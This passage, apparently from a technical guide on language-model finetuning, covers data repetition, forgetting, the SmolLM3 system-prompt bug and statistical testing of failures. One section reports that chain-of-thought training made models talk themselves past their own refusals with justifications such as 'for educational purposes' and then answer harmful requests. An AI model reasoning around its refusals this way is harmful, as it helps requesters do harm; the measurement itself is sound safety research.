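In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found an even larger advantage for repetition. They trained every model for 51,200 updates, each on a single example, and varied the number of distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME problems.

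| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The team had chosen the learning rate to suit the one-pass run, so a poor learning rate doesn't explain why that run did badly. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model's first choice was correct for nearly every training token. The loss on held-out examples was still rising as accuracy improved, so stopping at the minimum loss would have ended training too early. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on the training tokens instead.

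Much of the gain again came from models finishing their answers. The Olmo models completed 24% of their answers after one pass and about 89% after 32. Every run trained on the same number of end markers, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference. The team found no definite explanation and presents this as an open problem.

Overfitting does appear eventually. In the table, Qwen3 4B lost more than half its peak accuracy by 128 passes. Ren and colleagues tried to cause overfitting in Qwen3-14B by training it for 16 passes. With a learning rate that started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and decayed, results stayed stable or kept improving. Without the decay, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. At a constant 10⁻⁴, mathematics scores fell too, and the answers began to lengthen again.

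These results concern long solutions. Gekhman and colleagues found that extra passes over short answers did increasing harm when the facts were new to the model, so the benefit of repetition depends on the data being repeated.

### Reasoning traces from a card-table game

To find out which part of the data carries over to other subjects, Ren and colleagues compared their standard dataset with three alternatives. The first kept the final solutions but removed the chains of thought. The second, NuminaMath, had the same questions with short, human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The third, Countdown, had long chains of thought about an arithmetic game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after eight passes.

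| Training data | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with chains of thought | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, no chains of thought | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, improved both competition mathematics and programming. The game contains no code and little mathematics, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. The traces demonstrate how to try something, check it and go back if it fails. InternLM2.5-20B, which was much weaker at mathematics before training, gained less than one point from Countdown on each of the two mathematics tests.

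Training on NuminaMath nearly halved the programming score, which Ren and colleagues attribute to poor solutions in the dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate quality, because a Qwen model wrote the better solutions and people wrote the others. The Qwen model is related to the student, so its solutions probably also had lower perplexity for the student, which by itself predicts better results.

A solution can be good training data even if its final answer is wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3 7B on long Qwen3-8B solutions with right answers and another on long solutions with wrong answers. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0 on AIME24 and 29.3 on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 for the one trained on right answers. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and so contained more useful attempts. Long failed attempts can apparently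 be better training data than short solutions that skip steps.

### Long answers without the benefit

Smaller models copied the length of the chains of thought much more readily than the skill. After the standard training, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9 to 56.2 on MATH500, from 9.1 to 7.0 in programming and from 14.3 to 9.4 on GPQA, but it rose from 22.0 to 33.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its answers on MATH500 averaged 16,800 tokens, about three times as many as Qwen3-14B's. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

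Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the 1.7B and 14B models gave to the tokens of 11 long training solutions. The tokens on which the larger model had the clearest advantage included "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The smaller model seems to have learned how to do individual calculations better than it learned when to abandon one. Eleven solutions are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the endless checking.

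Parameter count is only a rough measure of a base model's strength. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but gained far less on AIME24 from the same mathematics data, rising from 1.7 to 16.7. Differences in pretraining data probably matter as much as size.

### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

The chains of thought also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers. The attack success rate was 20.0% for the base model, 23.3% after training on the solutions alone and 53.7% after training on the same solutions with chains of thought. The model trained without chains of thought scored higher on IFEval, so better instruction following can't explain the difference.

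The base model often gave a short refusal. After training with chains of thought, the model's reasoning might begin with a warning, continue with a justification such as "for educational purposes", and lead to a harmful answer. A search for typical phrases found this pattern in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 67.3% after training with chains of thought. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to work around obstacles in general, including its own refusals.

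### What a finetuned model forgets

These experiments mostly started from base models, which have few assistant skills to lose. The risk of losing skills is greater for a model that already follows instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Such losses can also make the new skill less useful. For example, a model may solve a mathematics problem but ignore a request to write only in lower case.

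In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on one task and measured how their performance on others changed. For SFT, they used correct responses by Llama 3.3 70B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

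| Model | Trained task | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this difference by how far training moves the model from its original predictions. They measure the distance on prompts from the new task as

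$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where π₀ is the original model and π the finetuned one. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is large when the finetuned model gives low probability to responses the original would often have written.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with wording A 40% of the time, wording B 20% of the time and wording C 0.1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If training only removes the wrong answers, A rises to about 67% and B to 33%. If the dataset always uses C, the model has to switch almost entirely to a wording it rarely used. Both trained models are always right, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one (the reverse of the direction in the formula) is 0.5 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Training on the model's own samples, called on-policy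 data, tends towards the first solution because the model rarely samples C.

In a small image-classification experiment, the distance D explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. With language models, D explained 71%. The image task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. Models finetuned on these labels forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself isn't what preserves old abilities.

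### Training on the model's own answers

If staying close to the original model limits forgetting, SFT on a model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting. On a science task, Shenfeld and colleagues repeatedly sampled new answers from the current model and trained it only on the correct ones. The model kept its old abilities about as well as with GRPO, although this method never pushed it away from wrong answers.

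Chen and colleagues got a very different result when they sampled the answers only once, before training. After two passes on MMLU questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 when it trained on the 70B model's answers. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass, the model was at least about as accurate on the trained task as with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

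The SFT loss may explain why the timing matters. If a model trains on a fresh, unfiltered sample of its own answers, the updates cancel out on average, because each answer appears as often as the model predicts. Keeping only correct answers makes the model more likely to answer correctly. But repeated training on a fixed set also teaches the model the exact wording of those few answers, which no longer match what it would write after the first updates.

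However, distance from the original model is an imperfect guide to forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' experiments. They also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT but left the model worse at the new task, even after ten passes over the data.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that this trade-off is unavoidable. They repeated the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points after training on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU, and the model kept essentially all of its other abilities. The smaller batch gives more updates per pass through the data, which makes up for the smaller steps at the lower learning rate.

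In a tool-use task, similar changes lowered the score on the new skill by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. The test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. The team also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes its own response and learns from the predictions of a copy that can see the demonstration. This on-policy method was less sensitive to its settings, but the model could still forget a great deal if the developer picked the version that scored best on the new task.

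On-policy data therefore makes it easier to keep old abilities but isn't necessary. A low learning rate may work for the same reason, by keeping the model close to its starting point. The dispute isn't settled, because Shenfeld and colleagues had tried dozens of settings with a three-billion-parameter model and still found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised finetuning.

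### Preparing the base model

Hugging Face reports that small learning rates also worked best for SmolLM3. Rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ beat larger ones by only a few points on average, but scores on AIME25 dropped sharply above 10⁻⁵. Training for five passes over the data instead of one added a few points on average and nearly doubled the LiveCodeBench score when the model wrote out its reasoning.

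Changing the base model had a larger effect. Before SFT, the team trained it for five passes over large collections of reasoning examples, a stage called mid-training. After SFT on the same mixture, the model scored nearly three times as high on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench as it had without mid-training, and ten points higher on GPQA. The gain isn't evidence that mid-training works differently from SFT, because the model also saw far more reasoning data in total.

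Mid-training also raised direct-answer scores on reasoning benchmarks by about four to six points. The "split brain" between reasoning and direct answers in the earlier SFT runs may therefore be due to their small amount of reasoning data rather than a fixed property of hybrid models. Hugging Face recommends skipping mid-training if the base model already has the skill or needs only a new style.

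*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) moves the preparation even earlier by including a small share of the specialist data in pretraining. The resulting models began finetuning with a lower loss on that subject, needed less adaptation and forgot less. When 2% of pretraining was devoted to the subject, they also usually scored several points higher on tests of music, chemistry and mathematics.

### Settings that can reverse a comparison

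The learning rate alone can determine whether a dataset appears to help or harm a model. The base model Qwen3-14B scored 37.5 in programming before finetuning. After one pass over Ren and colleagues' mathematics data, it scored 42.2 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 34.4 with 10⁻⁵. The lower rate protects old abilities in an instruction-tuned model, but with it the base model was still in the early dip in performance after that one pass.

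The effect of masking may also depend on training length and learning rate. Shi and colleagues found that training on the prompt reduces overfitting, so it should help more after many passes over the data than after one. The best learning rate also differs between model families, which could partly explain why Chatterjee and colleagues got opposite results for Mistral and Llama on the same data. Testing either idea would require varying the mask together with the training schedule.

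Comparing datasets or masks fairly requires a small search over learning rates and numbers of passes for each one, with several checkpoints saved during training. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint with the highest sum of new-task and old-task scores, or the one with the best new-task score within a fixed limit on forgetting. They found that a small subset of the old tasks is enough to guide this choice.

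## Testing finetuned models on their failures

A finetuning run can go smoothly and produce a model that scores well but fails at something obvious. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a guide to debugging, warns that a misconfigured network seldom triggers an error message and usually just performs slightly worse. To find such faults, a developer needs tests of particular behaviours, and the model's failures are a good source of such tests.

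### What the loss and the average miss

The training program computes the loss on whatever data it receives. If the processing code damages every training example, it probably damages the held-out examples too, so both losses fall and don't reveal the damage. *My Neural Network isn't working! What should I do?*, another debugging guide, also says that a falling error doesn't mean the network is learning anything useful.

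Benchmark averages can also hide faults. If a fault takes 20 points off one of nine benchmarks, the average falls by 2.2 points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. The average doesn't change if no benchmark uses the broken feature.

### The lost system prompts

The first hybrid version of SmolLM3 had reasonable benchmark scores. But when Hugging Face used the system prompt to give it a persona, such as a pirate, the model ignored the instruction every time. The team traced this to the training data. SmolLM3's chat template takes the system prompt from a separate field, and a bug in the processing code had emptied that field in every example, so the template inserted its default text, which describes a helpful assistant named SmolLM.

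In one training example, a user asks for help setting up an iPhone and the assistant answers as a vampire. The original system prompt had asked for a "vampire technologist", but the model saw the default prompt instead. The two SystemChats datasets, which contain the personas, made up 64% of the examples in the mixture. The model therefore saw many personas that no visible prompt had asked for, and it tended to switch character in the middle of a conversation.

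The loss could still fall on such data, because a vampire's advice about a phone is mostly ordinary advice, and once the first few words reveal the character, the rest of the reply is fairly predictable. Checking the loss mask wouldn't have exposed the bug either, because the usual mask excludes the system prompt whether it is right or wrong. Reading a few decoded examples would have exposed it, because they all contained the same default text.

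Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores. This suggests that the team's earlier comparisons of data mixtures still hold, but it also means that the team could not have found the bug from those scores. Hugging Face now advises developers to always try out a model by hand, even when its scores look fine.

### Reasoning that stopped after the first turn

SmolLM3's users choose between reasoning and direct answers with the commands "/think" and "/no_think". In an earlier project, the SmolLM3 team had noticed that a model trained only on single-turn reasoning didn't learn to reason in later turns. The team therefore built a test for this failure, modelled on ThinkFollow, an internal benchmark described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). ThinkFollow inserts the two commands at random points in a conversation.

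The SmolLM3 version took its prompts from Multi-IF, a set of multi-turn instructions, and checked whether the model's reasoning block was empty. The model failed badly at switching on reasoning after the first turn, probably because the long conversations in its training data were mostly examples of answering without reasoning. Conversations in the direct version of SystemChats averaged 6.3 turns, compared with 2 in the reasoning version. These counts seem to include both the user's and the assistant's messages, so a typical reasoning example was a single question and answer.

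To fix this, the team built a dataset called IFThink. They took single-turn instructions from Tülu 3 and had Qwen3-32B write instructions for a second and third turn, along with reasoning for every turn. Adding this data to the mixture greatly improved the results. However, the team had based IFThink on the procedure behind Multi-IF, so the training data closely resembled the test. The result shows that the model learned to switch modes in conversations of this kind, but ordinary conversations would be a harder test.

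Qwen's developers also put the commands at random points in their training conversations. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on ThinkFollow after the SFT stage that combined the two modes, and 98.9 after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning-mode scores on AIME24 and the knowledge test MMLU-Redux changed by half a point or less in that last stage. Testing on those two benchmarks alone would have missed a large improvement in how reliably the model followed users' commands.

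*Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that current models with reasoning switched off still write out inferences in the visible answer, especially on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A test of direct mode should therefore check the answer for inferences, as well as checking that the reasoning block is empty.

### Training examples that stay unlearned

Finetuned models can also fail on their training data. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested models on the examples used to finetune them. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of these examples remained unlearned after the training loss had levelled off.

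This figure depends on an unusual test, in which Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. They sampled the model's answer five times and counted the example as unlearned if less than 20% of the answers were correct, which means that none were.

Suppose there are four options, as in the paper's illustration, and the model guesses independently each time. The chance of five wrong answers is

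$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24.$$

Pure guessing would thus mark 24% of the examples as unlearned, more than the 15.3% observed. The model could also have a fixed preference, such as always choosing option A when unsure. It would then give the same answer every time, and the test would flag the three quarters of guessed examples where that answer is wrong. Guessing on about a fifth of the data would then produce the whole 15.3%. Xue and colleagues report that the flagged examples stay the same across random seeds, which counts against independent guessing but is expected from a fixed preference.

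The multiple-choice format matters because many of the models had trained on free-text answers. Such a model might reproduce a response word for word when given the original prompt, yet pick the wrong letter in the test. A model may also recognise the best option without having learned to write it. Asking for the original response as well, and shuffling the options, would help to separate these cases. The 15.3% therefore suggests that models don't learn some of their training examples, but it isn't a reliable measure of how many.

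### Five causes and five interventions

Xue and colleagues sorted the unlearned examples into five groups and tried a remedy for each. The table shows each group's share of the unlearned examples, as a percentage, and the effect of its remedy. The effect in the first row is the gain over ordinary SFT on medical questions, and the other rows show Qwen-7B's accuracy before and after the remedy.

| Proposed cause | Share | Intervention | Effect |
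|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | 18.7% | further pretraining on related documents, then SFT again | +8.3 points |
| The data contradicts what the base model believes | 13.2% | further pretraining on verified sources | 68.1 → 70.9 |
| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% | remove wrong examples and put conflicting ones in separate batches | 82.3 → 85.1 |
| Later training overwrites earlier examples | 17.4% | shuffle the data and repeat subsets whose accuracy drops | 78.5 → 79.8 |
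| Too little training | 14.6% | add passes until validation results stop improving | 88.2 → 90.1 |

The shares add up to 78%, so more than a fifth of the unlearned examples have no listed cause.

The evidence is strongest for missing knowledge. On four specialist datasets, increasing SFT from two passes to ten added only 1.0 to 1.4 points, while further pretraining added 7.9 to 8.7. The team's conclusion that more SFT can't fill such gaps is too strong, because Gekhman and colleagues' model learned every unknown fact after 50 passes. But it also became much worse at recalling other facts, so it may be better to leave some examples unlearned, including those with wrong answers.

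Some of the other interventions combine several changes. For conflicting examples, removing the wrong ones raised Qwen-7B's accuracy by 1.5 points, separating the rest into different batches raised it by 2.2, and doing both gave the full 2.8. It isn't obvious why separate batches should help, since the model still trains on both answers. Overwritten examples improved most in the first tenth of the summarisation data, where a measure of overlap with the reference text rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Many training programs already shuffle their data, so this remedy should help their users less.

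Most of these results are gains in overall accuracy, which almost any sensible improvement to training could produce. A stronger test of the five causes would apply every intervention to every group of examples. If the diagnosis is right, extra documents should help examples that lack background knowledge much more than examples that contradict each other.

An intervention can also harm a model's other abilities, which a developer would miss by retesting only the missing facts. After further pretraining to fill its gaps, OLMo2-7B did worse on all six general benchmarks, with losses ranging from 1.2% on a reasoning test to 8.1% on a multilingual one. The paper's main text describes the OLMo2 results as similar to the gains in the other models, but its appendix attributes these losses to the difficulty of absorbing new and conflicting information.

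### Checking the data before blaming the model

The steps below are practical advice, each addressing a kind of failure described above. The easiest is to decode a batch after the software has applied the template and print every token with its mask. Axolotl has a debugging option for this. *template free* explains that the output shows each token with its label and ID, and that a label of −100 excludes the token from the loss. Fireworks' *Debug SFT tokenization* describes a similar file for the company's finetuning service, with up to 20 processed examples per job. The file gives each example's line number in the original dataset, so a developer can compare the processed text with its source and notice problems such as a missing system prompt.

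Twenty examples are enough to catch a fault that affects all the data, but not a rare one. If 1% of examples are damaged, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. It helps to look at several examples from each dataset in the mixture, as well as the longest and shortest ones.

The developer should also decode a prompt from the running application. In an example on hamel.dev, the training data had a newline before the marker that opens a turn, but the server's prompt didn't. The training data had the tokens 6504, 13, 32001, where 13 is the newline, and the server's prompt had 6504, 32001.

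The next step is to train on a handful of examples until the model has memorised them. *Practical Tips when Training Neural Networks* (Hanna, 2023) recommends doing this with a single batch, whose loss should come close to zero. For SFT, the developer should then give the model the same prompts through the application and check that it writes the memorised responses and stops. This check is needed because the loss also falls to zero with a mask that excludes every token.

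This test is more useful with carefully chosen examples. Suppose two examples contain the same question, but one system prompt tells the model to answer as a pirate and the other as a vampire. If the software drops the system prompts, the two inputs become identical. At the first word where the answers differ, the model can then do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, so the average loss there can't fall below 0.69. If the software keeps the prompts, the loss there can fall to almost zero. This test would have revealed SmolLM3's bug within minutes.

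### Collecting failures and sorting them

Once the model passes these checks, the most useful test cases come from people using it. For each failure, the developer should save the whole conversation, the exact tokens the model received, the sampling settings, the output and a description of a good answer. A failure is hard to retest from a report that says only that the model "ignored the instructions".

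The next task is to find out why each case failed. The checks in the table are ordered roughly by cost.

| Check | Finding | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the failed prompt | it differs from the training format | the application's template |
| Search the training data for similar requests | there are none | add examples of that kind |
| Compare the answers to similar requests | they contradict each other | correct or remove examples |
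| Ask the base model, with worked examples in the prompt | it doesn't know the fact | supply the fact in the prompt, or try further pretraining |
| Test earlier checkpoints | they gave the right answer | the length of training, learning rate or mixture |

SmolLM3's reasoning failure belongs in the second row. Its persona failure is harder to place because the error was in the training examples, and the application's prompt was correct. Comparing the prompt with the examples would have revealed the difference, but the fix was to repair the data rather than the template.

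The developer should then change one factor and train again. Adding data changes more than one, because it also adds updates and makes every other dataset a smaller part of the mixture. The developer can test whether the content of the new examples matters by doing a second run that adds the same amount of ordinary data instead.

Each new model needs three sets of tests. The first is the collection of failures. The second is a fresh set of similar requests, chosen without checking whether the model handles them correctly. The third is a regression set of things the model already does well and must keep doing, including refusals that users depend on. It is best to prepare the regression set before training. The SmolLM3 team began training before many of its benchmarks were ready, and its long-document test arrived only days before the release, which Hugging Face describes as a mistake.

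### Why failures improve without a fix

When a developer retests only the cases that a model failed, the results will tend to improve even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model samples its answers with some randomness and gets each of 500 requests right 80% of the time. One round of testing will produce about 100 failures. If the developer reruns those 100 on the same model, about 80 will pass, so a change to the training data that had no effect would appear to have fixed most of the failures.

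The regression set has the opposite bias. If the developer fills it with 100 requests that the model passed once, the same model will fail about 20 of them on the next run, so the useless change will also appear to have broken something.

Making the model always choose its most likely token only partly removes random variation from the comparison. The old model will then give the same answers each time, but any new training run shifts the probabilities slightly, and some borderline answers will flip. The proper comparison is therefore with a second model trained on the old recipe with a different random seed. Testing each case several times before adding it to the collection also helps, because a request that the model handles correctly half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

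The fresh set avoids both biases because the developer didn't choose its cases by their results. It also measures whether the model has improved on this kind of request in general, which is the more important question.

### How much 100 cases can tell

Suppose a developer retests 100 failures on a new model and 30 pass. If these are a random sample of such failures, the true pass rate could still be well above or below 30%. The usual 95% interval is

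$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}},$$

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations and found that with 100 questions it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small tests they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays accurate near 0% and 100%. Here the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 40%.

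The difference between the usual confidence interval and the Wilson interval matters most for a regression set. If all 100 cases pass, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval includes true failure rates of up to 3.7%, which may be far too high for something like a medical warning.

Now suppose that a model retrained on the old recipe passes 20 of the same 100 failures, so the new data seems responsible for a gain of ten. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases only one of the two models passes. If the new model alone passes 12 and the retrained model alone passes 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. If the numbers are 25 and 15, the gain is still ten, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend comparing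 models case by case when both have answered the same questions.

All these calculations assume the cases are independent. A hundred failures from ten long conversations contain much less information than a hundred from different users, because one misunderstanding may have caused ten of them.

### Keeping some failures out of training

Developers can write correct answers for a collection of failures and add them to the training data, but after a few passes the model may have only memorised those answers. It could then pass all 100 cases and still fail when a user words the same request differently.

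A developer who wants to train on failures should therefore set some aside for testing first. All the messages from one conversation, and near copies of the same request, should stay in the same group. Testing on only some of the failures makes the result less precise. With 50 cases instead of 100, a pass rate of 30% has a Wilson interval from 19% to 44%. Hugging Face recommends searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the tests, which catches copies but can miss paraphrases.

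Even failures kept out of the training data gradually become less useful as a test when a developer keeps using them to choose between models. If a developer finetunes a model on each of 20 versions of the data and keeps the one that passes the most cases, part of that model's lead will be luck, as it was when Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 loss weightings. The developer needs to test the final model on cases that weren't used to choose it.

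The regression set can still include failures that the developer has trained on. Passing these cases is weak evidence, but if a later model fails one whose answer was in its training data, something probably went wrong in the new run.
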